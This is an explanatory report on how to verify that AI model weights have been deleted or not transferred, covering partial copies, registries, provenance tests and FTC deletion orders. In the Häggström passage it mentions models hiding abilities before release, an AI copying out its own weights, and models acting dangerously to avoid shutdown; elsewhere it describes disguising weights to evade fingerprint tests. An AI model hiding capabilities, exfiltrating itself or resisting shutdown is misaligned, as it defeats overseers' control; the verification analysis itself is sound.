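Developers rarely store a large model as one file. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model as 163 files, and a holder who deleted one of them would still have more than 99 per cent of the weights. Ordinary software would fail to load the rest, but a programmer could make it skip or replace the missing layer. Since some models can lose many layers before their scores on simple tests fall sharply, recovering the model would probably cost almost nothing.

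How the developer divided the model matters more than the number of files. If each of eight files contains an eighth of every matrix, losing one damages every layer, and the holder would probably need to do some retraining. Nobody seems to have measured how much. In a mixture-of-experts model, a missing file might contain only experts, and the model can often work without some of those.

Storage systems also split data into fragments so that it can survive losses. Facebook's f4 system, which the company described in 2014, divides data into ten pieces and calculates four more from them. Any ten of the fourteen can restore the original, so the data is still fully recoverable after four pieces are destroyed.

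An encrypted copy is a different kind of partial copy, because it contains all the weights but is useless without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The recovery cost is 1 for the encrypted file without the key, 1 for the key without the file, and 0 for the two together. The key takes up only 32 bytes, so a pledge that covered only files above a certain size would not cover it.

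Secret sharing goes further and removes the distinction between the file and the key. In the simplest version, a program generates a random string of bits as long as the model and combines the two, flipping each of the model's bits wherever the random string has a 1:

model: 10110010

share 1 (random): 01101100

share 2 (combined): 11011110

Applying share 1 to share 2 in the same way recovers the model. Either share alone is random noise, and no amount of computing power can extract anything about the weights from it, because it is equally consistent with every possible model of that size.

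In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that also works when some shares are missing. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, such as 7, a program picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and gives each person one point on it. With a slope of 5, the points are (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite set of numbers so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. A developer would normally encrypt the model and divide the key this way, because if it divided the model itself, every share would be as big as the model.

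These methods make "possession of the weights" a poor test when several people hold parts. If three companies each kept a copy of the encrypted file and one of Shamir's shares of the key, each could truthfully swear that it had no usable weights, yet any two could restore the model within a few hours. The same can happen without cryptography, as when one company has a base model and another has the difference between it and the final model.

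A pledge therefore needs a combination rule that counts together the parts held by everyone who might cooperate. But the rule should not ban all divided custody, which can be a useful safeguard. For example, two governments that distrust each other might agree to keep a model only if neither could open it alone.

### The EU's inventory duty

A developer needs a list of its copies to apply any of these rules. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring one. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect unreleased model parameters, and the first objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The listed way to achieve this is a secure internal registry of these devices and locations. Other measures include alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device, and encryption with the keys on a Trusted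 Platform Module, a chip that stores keys securely.

The Code dates from 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

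The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity and came a few weeks after well-publicised security incidents at several large AI laboratories. The Office could presumably ask how a developer keeps its registry, though there is no public sign that it has.

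The registry would be a good starting point for a deletion, but its purpose is to prevent theft, and it has gaps when used for anything else:

- It records places, not files. An entry for a storage cluster doesn't show whether the cluster holds one final model or 400 checkpoints.
- The Code's glossary doesn't define "parameters". It counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model but doesn't mention quantized copies, adapters or optimizer files.
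- A developer may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective.
- The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can download. A developer could let its records lapse as open models catch up, and then receive an order to delete the older model.
- The commitment ends when the developer has "securely deleted" the parameters, another term that the glossary leaves undefined.

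The last gap matters most for a pledge, because an inspector would need the registry just when the developer no longer had to maintain it. The Code requires developers to keep some documents for ten years, but these cover the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, not the registry. A deletion pledge should require the developer to keep the final registry and record in it which files were at each location and when the developer erased them.

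### Promises to keep the weights

Some developers have promised to keep model weights rather than delete them. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It called this a small, low-cost first step that could let it make old models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under the new policy, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic is concerned that retiring models takes them away from users who value them, limits research, and poses possible risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves.

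Preserving model weights is cheap. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 TB. Keeping a few terabytes in ordinary cloud storage costs a few hundred dollars a year, or perhaps $10,000 over 30 years with spare copies. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of any model that took more than $10 million to train. A company that secretly kept a model it had promised to delete would pay just as little, so storage costs are unlikely to deter companies from breaking a deletion pledge.

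Preservation is also easier to check than deletion. With a proof of retrievability, a developer registers a short fingerprint of the file and later answers random challenges that it can answer only if it still has the file. The developer doesn't have to reveal the file. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the model, because a developer could otherwise register a file full of zeros.

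The two promises conflict if somebody orders Anthropic to delete a model, or if Anthropic itself finds a reason to delete one. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström argues that the second case is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving weights. He accepts that there is a considerable case for preservation but distrusts the tests that developers run before release, because a capable model may hide its abilities and users have often discovered new ones months after a launch. He imagines a future Claude model that turns out, after its release, to be extremely dangerous in building biological weapons, in hacking or in improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out.

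Häggström also rejects the argument that models will be less likely to behave dangerously to avoid being shut down if they know their weights are safe. He writes that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have built and deployed that AI.

Häggström's scenario shows that the promise needs an exception, but not necessarily that Anthropic should have made no promise. Most retired models are weaker than those still in service, so a thief would gain little from stealing them. One encrypted copy on a disconnected machine is also much harder to steal than a model running on thousands of servers. A reader of his post suggested keeping a dangerous model in an isolated facility for a limited time, so that researchers could study what had gone wrong, and then deleting it. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, and the parties to a treaty might not believe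 that only one copy remained. An exception would also give less assurance to users, and to the models if they have interests, because the company could set the promise aside when it judged a model too dangerous.

Anthropic can fulfill its promise by keeping one complete copy of each model, so it could delete the checkpoints, optimizer files and spare backups. A deletion pledge must cover even that one copy, unless it expressly allows an archive and states who holds the key.

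While a company exists, it can preserve its weights without breaking a non-transfer pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), notes that Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and suggests that it arrange for others to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release. Both the handover and the release would be transfers, so a company that wants to make both promises has to decide in advance which one will apply if it goes bankrupt.

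## How to tell whether a file is a copy

An inspector who finds an unlabelled file on a developer's server has to work out whether it came from a model that the developer promised to delete. If the file is an exact copy of one on record, a computer can confirm this in minutes with almost no chance of error. If anything in it has changed, the inspector needs statistical tests, which are sometimes wrong.

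### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with SHA-256, the most common function, nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. If a file on the server has the same SHA-256 hash as the deleted model, it is an exact copy. The inspector doesn't need a copy of the model to check this, because the developer can provide the hash without revealing any weights.

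Different hashes show that two files differ, but not by how much. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25.

A tiny change to one of the 166.72 billion weights in the Olmo example would give the file a new hash, but the model would answer as before. Saving the model at another precision, dividing it among a different number of files or renaming one of its arrays has the same effect, and quantizing it changes nearly every byte.

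An inspector can convert the weights to a standard format and hash each array separately. This would identify a model even after some of these changes, such as renaming its arrays or dividing its files differently. It would also find some partial copies, such as a pruned model whose remaining experts are unchanged. But it would fail if someone added a little random noise to every weight, which takes a few lines of code.

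### Signed lists of files

Developers already use hashes to let customers check that a downloaded model is genuine. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, writes the hashes to a list called a manifest, and signs it with the developer's private key. A customer with the matching public key can check who signed the manifest and whether any file has changed since.

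If the training software signed a manifest whenever it saved a checkpoint, and an outside party kept the manifests, an inspector could also use them to search the developer's storage for every listed file. Any match after the deletion deadline would prove a breach.

However, a manifest covers only the files someone chose to list. Model signing protects customers from tampering, so a developer selling a model has every reason to list all its files. But a developer hiding a checkpoint would leave it out, and the signature on the shorter list would still be valid.

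### The same model in different numbers

An inspector could instead compare the weights directly and allow for small differences. This works for most fine-tuned variants, whose weights stay close to those of the base model. But someone who wants to disguise a model can change its weights a great deal without changing what it does.

A network of two neurons is enough to show this. Each neuron multiplies the input x by an incoming weight w, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight v. The network adds the two results:

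output = v₁ × max(0, w₁x) + v₂ × max(0, w₂x)

| Version | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Neurons swapped | −1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Swapped and rescaled | −0.5 | 8 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |

Swapping the neurons changes only the order of the addition. The last row also halves one neuron's incoming weight and doubles its outgoing weight, then multiplies the other's incoming weight by ten and divides its outgoing weight by ten. These changes cancel, so all three versions give the same output for every x. But the cosine similarity between the first and last rows of weights is only 0.04, where 1 means the same proportions and 0 means no resemblance.

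Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers. The number of ways to order the neurons in one layer has more than 53,000 digits. A program can reorder them all without any training, and the disguised model has a recovery cost of 0.

### Tests that need the weights

Each neuron starts with random weights, so two models trained separately from scratch would have a similar neuron 500 only by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the neurons slightly but leaves them in the same order. If the neurons of two models match in the same order, one model almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor.

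Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their program pairs each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. It then calculates how closely the pairing follows the neurons' original order. For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so the program can calculate the p-value, the probability that a pairing would follow that order at least as closely by chance alone.

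They applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. They also tested Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, against Llama 2 70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to store, which confirms what Mistral's chief executive had said about the model's origin.

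Because these p-values are exact, an inspector can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. An inspector who flags only files with a p-value below one in a million will wrongly flag about one unrelated model in a million. This doesn't limit how many copies the test misses, though, and a holder can defeat the test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the test that withstands shuffling. In most current language models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and reordering one set without reordering the other in the same way breaks the model. The test runs sample text through both models, matches their neurons once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It again separated all the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones. It even worked after the researchers replaced the neurons,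 one layer at a time, with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old ones.

The second version doesn't give exact p-values. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a valid test, with no false alarms, but 141 pairs are too few to directly rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

Both versions show that two models are related but not how. If a developer has promised to delete a model it fine-tuned from Llama, every other Llama variant on its servers will test as related to that model, including those it downloaded lawfully. For a variant of a public base model, the inspector has to find out whether a file contains the changes from the developer's own fine-tuning.

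### Tests that need only outputs

Under a non-transfer pledge, an inspector may suspect that another company is running the model but have no access to that company's files. The inspector can still send prompts to the company's service and study the answers.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often a suspect model and its candidate parent choose the same next token after a random prompt. Because unrelated models also often agree, the researchers compare the suspect with a set of control models known not to be its parents. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any control.

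The test was run on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported matches were right, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. Using more prompts found more derived models but made the test less precise, because it also picked up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, 55 per cent of the matches were right in one set of models and under 10 per cent in the other, which included many specialised models. A medical model, for example, may agree with another medical model because both learned the same subject.

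*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing for traces of the order of the training data, which an unrelated model could not have learned. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order is random, and only a model from that training run should assign higher probability to the later examples. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example and correlates it with the example's position in the run.

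The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough examples. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned variants of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states, so the test can also detect a mislabelled file.

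These p-values are also exact, but the test needs the training order, which only the developer has. A developer looking for stolen copies of its model can run the test itself. An inspector checking the developer would need to get the order from that developer, ideally through a deposit made before any dispute began. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. Their test also takes many queries, about 5 million tokens for each OLMo variant.

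Both kinds of output test are easier to evade than to run. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, makes the usual assumption that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to detect the test's prompts and answer them differently.

### Compression, merging and long training

Many newer tests reduce a model to a fingerprint, a compact measurement that should still identify the model after its weights are changed. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a test that is unaffected by reordering, rescaling and several other rewrites that leave a model's function unchanged. It measures the distance between two models on a scale from 0 to about 1.571. The medians below are for a varied set of open models, except that each figure for quantization comes from a single model.

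| Relationship between the two models | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.02 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.26 |
| Original and 3-bit copy | 0.53 |
| Base and fine-tuned variant | 0.14 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.15 |
| Original and a copy with narrower layers | 1.06 |
| Original and the same model after long further pretraining | 1.44 |
| Original and a copy pruned, then retrained by distillation | 1.565 |
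| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 |

The fingerprint easily distinguishes quantized copies, variants and merged models, which are the copies most useful to a holder, from unrelated models. It is less reliable after long further training, and it fails after pruning followed by distillation, in which the pruned model is trained on a larger model's outputs. The one related pair it missed in Ritch's main test was Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had made from the 8B model in this way. Zhu and colleagues' second test identified that pair and showed which layers Meta had kept. An inspector should therefore run more than one kind of test.

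Some older fingerprints fail on pruned copies. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with pruned versions of it and found that a fingerprint that compares weights directly showed almost no similarity. Fingerprints that measure how a model processes sample text tend to do better. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested one based on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, and found a similarity of at least 0.9879 for every pruned copy.

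Merging is less of an obstacle, because a merged model is close to a weighted average of its parents. Bin Adil and Aamir (*modelDNA*, 2026) read small samples from the same positions in each model and calculated which mixture of the parents best matched the merged model. For one model whose creator had published the proportions as 36, 34 and 30 per cent, they got 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. The method needs a list of possible parents, but an inspector looking for a deleted model would have one if somebody had kept that model's fingerprint.

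Their tool also identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in a test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. But it reported no match for SOLAR 10.7B, which Upstage built by stacking two copies of Mistral 7B's layers, because the tool can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

How well a fingerprint survives long training depends on the method. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report strong results for models trained on trillions more tokens. Their method compares the arrays that turn tokens into numbers, and works even if the models use different vocabularies. On a public benchmark, it found every related pair at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, while four other methods found between 37.4 and 99.2 per cent of them.

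These figures mostly describe models that nobody had tried to disguise. Ritch did not test Spanner against an adversary, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of rewrites might escape their method. *SELF* (2025) showed that someone who can choose the inputs to one weight-based fingerprint can make an unrelated model look like a match, so the parties should fix the inputs before anyone runs a test.

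The tests also need a working model or readable weights. An inspector would first have to reassemble a model from its optimizer files or attach an adapter to its base model, and could not fingerprint an encrypted file without its key.

### Three disputes

In May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. When users renamed the arrays in Llama3-V's files, the model ran on MiniCPM's code, and its weights looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added. Renaming arrays or adding noise changes a file's hash, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the similarity.

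The outputs gave further evidence. Zhang and Goldstein recount that investigators asked the suspected copy for the modern equivalents of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. The MiniCPM team had trained its model on ancient characters from unpublished data, so an independent model should not have been able to identify them. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model. This kind of test is persuasive because the knowledge is so unusual, but it works only if the original developer has such knowledge, and nobody has measured its error rate.

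The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was much less clear. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) used the standard deviation to measure how widely the weights vary in each layer, which gave a curve across the layers for each of four kinds of attention matrix. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

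Huawei denied the accusation. The laboratory behind Pangu said it had developed the model independently, not by further training another company's model. A Pangu developer also criticised the method, saying it gave scores above 0.8 for other pairs of models from different companies.

The criticism has some merit. The method reduces each large matrix to one number, and these numbers may rise and fall in similar ways in models with similar designs. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. They also argued that the fingerprint must be robust because it had survived Pangu's training on 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that the accusation is true. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, however, the same method found 99.2 per cent of related pairs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The score is good reason to investigate, but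 it isn't proof. Yoon and colleagues' analysis later went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

A Chinese court has accepted a direct comparison of two models as evidence. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had an effect that redraws users as comic-book characters, and a rival app, B612, introduced a similar one. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that B612's operator had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. The two models were highly similar in both respects, and the operator had not shown that it developed its own. The court could decide without a p-value because it could ask the operator to explain the resemblance. An inspector with the power to demand training records could do the same.

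### What the error rates mean for 10,000 files

An accusation concerns one pair of models, but an inspection may involve thousands of files. Suppose a server holds 10,000 model files, of which 10 came from the deleted model. Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, an older test that uses only outputs, on models with documented parents. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs raised a false alarm, Spanner detected 98.8 per cent of the parent–child pairs and PhyloLM 66.3 per cent. If the same rates held on the server, the inspector could expect:

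| | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies found, out of 10 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| False alarms, out of 9,990 other files | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 6% |
| Chance of finding all 10 copies | 89% | 2% |

With Spanner, the calculation for the share of alarms that are right is:

9.88 ÷ (9.88 + 99.9) = 0.09

Even with the better test, about ten in eleven alarms would be false, because the unrelated files outnumber the copies by almost a thousand to one. The 90 to 95 per cent precision that Nikolić and colleagues report is consistent with this, because their larger set of models had few unrelated ones to raise false alarms. Of its 531 models, 383 were derived from another model in the set.

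An alarm should therefore lead to further investigation. Spanner would cut the number of files to investigate from 10,000 to about 110, and the inspector could then examine those files' training logs and run more tests. Many of the false alarms would probably come in groups, since 400 checkpoints from one unrelated training run are likely to give similar results. A test with exact p-values would help even more, because at a threshold of one in a million, the expected number of false alarms among 9,990 files is 0.01.

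Missed copies are a more serious problem for a deletion pledge than false alarms, since one surviving copy is enough to defeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir set their tool's thresholds to avoid false accusations, which they consider the worst mistake such a tool can make, and accept that it will miss some copies. An inspector might prefer a looser threshold, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer copies. Even a looser threshold may not be enough, because the 89 per cent in the table is based on the assumption that misses happen at random. A developer that wanted to keep one copy could run the published tests on it first and disguise it until none of them raised an alarm.

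## How court and regulator orders have defined what must be destroyed

A test for copies is useful only once someone has decided which files count. Most orders to destroy AI models have come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and privacy law. The FTC requires a company to delete whatever it developed with data it had no right to use, rather than identifying a model by its name, size or hash. This lineage definition covers a disguised copy as fully as an exact one, because shuffling a model's neurons doesn't change what the company trained it on. It is much less clear how the definition applies to the other files that training leaves behind.

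### The FTC's formula

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep the algorithms it had trained on the data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not reverse the value those algorithms had gained. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested Facebook users' personal data to target advertisements. That November the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any information or work product, including algorithms and equations, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. The company had closed the year before, so the order showed little about how this wording would work in a running business.

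Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, a law review article, follows the wording through later cases:

| Order | What the company had to delete besides the original data |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Information or work product, including algorithms and equations, with any origin in the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with the data, and face embeddings |
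| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms, in nearly the same words |
| Ring, 2023 | Models or algorithms developed from staff review and annotation of customers' videos, unless deletion is technically infeasible |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Data, models or algorithms derived wholly or partly from customers' images |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Models, algorithms or derived data developed wholly or partly with the data |
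| Avast, 2024 | Models, algorithms or software based on the data |

Small differences in wording change which files the orders cover. "Information or work product" covers almost any file, including optimizer files and the difference between two models. "Models or algorithms" is narrower, and a company could argue that a file of running averages is neither. The X-Mode order's "derived data" covers some of the files that the narrower phrase might exclude.

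The Ring order is the weakest of these. It applies only to models developed from people watching and labelling the videos, and it makes an exception where deletion is technically infeasible. A company whose records are too poor to show which models used which videos might say that it can't feasibly delete the right ones.

The FTC has also let companies keep models that it might have ordered them to delete. In 2023, it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, and barred Amazon from using improperly kept recordings to build or improve models in future. It did not require Amazon to delete the models the company had already improved with such recordings.

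### Testing the Everalbum order on real files

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It trained face-recognition software on its users' photos, used the software to group pictures by person, and offered face recognition to business customers. The FTC accused it of misleading users about their control over the app's face-recognition feature and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting wrongdoing.

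The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company behind Ever 90 days to delete its "Affected Work Product". The term means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Biometric information includes pictures of faces.

The order deals with face embeddings separately. A face-recognition model converts each photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares these lists to decide whether two photos show the same person. Embeddings are the model's outputs, so deleting the model would leave them in place, and another program could still compare them. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the embeddings of every user who had not expressly consented to them. There was no such exception for models, so Everalbum had to delete a model trained on Ever users' photos even if some of those users had agreed.

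Checkpoints, optimizer files, adapters and backups do not appear in the order. Suppose the company had first trained a model on public photos, then continued with its users' photos and saved everything along the way. Applied to those files, the definition gives these results:

| File | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Final model, at any precision | Yes |
| Checkpoint saved after training on users' photos began | Almost certainly, because it is a working model |
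| Checkpoint saved before then | No |
| Optimizer file that includes the master weights | By implication, because it contains the model |
| Optimizer's running averages alone | Doubtful |
| Adapter trained on users' photos | Probably, if part of a model counts as a model |
| Adapter trained on other data, for a base that used the photos | Unclear |
| Difference between the public-photo checkpoint and the final model | Unclear |
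| Backup of the final model | Yes, within the same 90 days |

The difference file is the most serious gap. The company may lawfully keep the checkpoint saved before training on the users' photos, and adding the difference to that checkpoint gives the final model exactly. Under the Cambridge Analytica wording, the difference file is plainly information that originated in part from the data. Under the Everalbum wording, the FTC would have to argue that a table of differences between weights is a model or an algorithm.

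Distillation raises a similar problem. Before the deadline, the company could have run the old model on public photos, saved the embeddings, and trained a new model to produce the same ones. The new model would never have processed a user's photo, so it would have been developed "in part using" users' photos only if indirect use counts. The clause on embeddings would not cover the saved embeddings, because they would come from public photos.

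"Algorithms", however, may cover too much. If engineers chose their training settings by testing them on users' photos, they arguably developed those settings, and perhaps the training code, in part with the photos. The FTC probably didn't intend the company to delete its source code, but the definition doesn't exclude that code.

A lawyer for the FTC could answer that judges read an order in light of its purpose. A company that kept its master weights and called them an optimizer file would have a poor case, especially since the agreement allows the FTC's complaint to be used in interpreting the order and rules out side understandings that contradict it. This argument works well against deliberate evasion but is less useful for preventing honest mistakes, such as overlooking the optimizer files because the order mentions only models. The parties to a treaty may also have no judge to interpret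 its purpose.

### Sworn statements and legal holds

The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word, backed by the threat of prosecution. The company had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted its models. The FTC could then demand further sworn reports within ten days, inspect records and interview willing employees. For ten years, Everalbum had to create the records needed to show that it had complied, and keep each one for five years.

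The order does not require a list of the deleted files, their hashes or the places where the company stored them. The person who signs the statement, who may not be an engineer, therefore decides what "models or algorithms" means.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns of this problem in trade-secret cases. It advises that a layperson's unsupported assurance of technical compliance may not satisfy a court, and that companies should consider having qualified consultants check and document their compliance. It also suggests that anyone seeking an urgent order should ask for it to cover AI tools "developed, trained, or prompted using or with reference to" the protected information. The word "prompted" would extend the order to tools that were never trained on that information, such as an assistant that has secret documents in its stored instructions but not in its weights.

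The Everalbum order has one general exception, which let the company keep any model, photo or embedding that a government agency had asked for or that the law required it to keep, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe in its sworn statement what it was keeping and which legal duty prevented deletion. Once the duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so.

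Without such an exception, a company could face one order to destroy a model and another to preserve it. But lawsuits can last for years, and meanwhile the company has a complete copy that costs nothing to recover. The exception lets the company keep and disclose the copy for the legal purpose, but does not expressly forbid it to run the model, copy it or train another from it. The exception also does not require the company to move the copy to a locked archive or give the key to somebody else. A pledge could require both with little added burden.

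The orders make no exception for scheduled backups, so a company whose backups still exist after the 90 days would have to remove the model from them before it could truthfully swear to the deletion. The number of companies under these orders that have done so isn't public.

### Copies that other companies hold

The Everalbum order bound the company, its officers, agents and employees, and anyone acting in concert with them who knew of the order. A business customer with its own copy of the software would not normally fall into any of these groups.

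The FTC went further with Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Two outside companies had helped build Rite Aid's database of suspects. According to an FTC press release, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and "direct third parties to delete" theirs.

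Under the press release's wording, Rite Aid could comply by telling recipients to delete the files, even if they did not. The FTC may not have been able to reasonably demand more of a company whose contracts gave it no right to enforce deletion. A developer that writes its contracts before making a pledge can do better by requiring each recipient to certify deletion and allow an audit.

Neither approach works for a model whose weights are public because, as Wilf-Townsend notes, court orders generally don't bind people who were not party to the case.

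### What Clarifai says it deleted

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a young image-recognition company. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer. Clarifai used the photos to train face-recognition models.

The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. The order forbids both companies to misrepresent how they collect and share personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* notes that the settlement did not require Clarifai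 to delete anything.

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photo data, according to a document that Reuters saw and that PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) describes. On 16 April it told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and that no third party had received the data from it. The certification to the FTC, as reported, covers only the photos, though news reports often merge the two statements. A false statement about the models would probably carry less legal risk for Clarifai than one in a sworn report under an FTC order.

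Clarifai has not said publicly which files it deleted. "Any models trained on the data" could mean only the final versions, or also checkpoints, backups, embeddings, and newer models that started from the old weights. The newer models matter most after 12 years, because a company that keeps improving a product may have stopped using the 2014 model long ago but still use models built from it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows how long the models were in use, or whether they survive elsewhere through licences or derived models. Clarifai's statement that it did not share the data does not cover whether it shared the models.

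### South Korea's order to Alipay

Regulators outside the United States have begun ordering companies to destroy models. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay, the Chinese payments company, to destroy a scoring model. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay used the data to build the model, which estimated for Apple how likely each user was to have too little money for a payment. Most of these users did not use Apple's services. The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

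The commission identified the model by its function, which was to calculate one particular score. This is clear enough for a company that has one such model. It would poorly describe a general-purpose model, which has no single function and may have hundreds of variants under other names. Even with a small scoring model, the developer could retrain the same weights for another task and say that the scoring model no longer existed.

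### When a little bad data condemns a whole model

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the words "in part" in the FTC's formula. He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. Shakespeare's complete works, his example, come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, the formula would require OpenAI to delete GPT-4, even though the model would have been able to write code or translate documents almost as well without them. A single unlawfully used blog post of 500 words would have the same effect.

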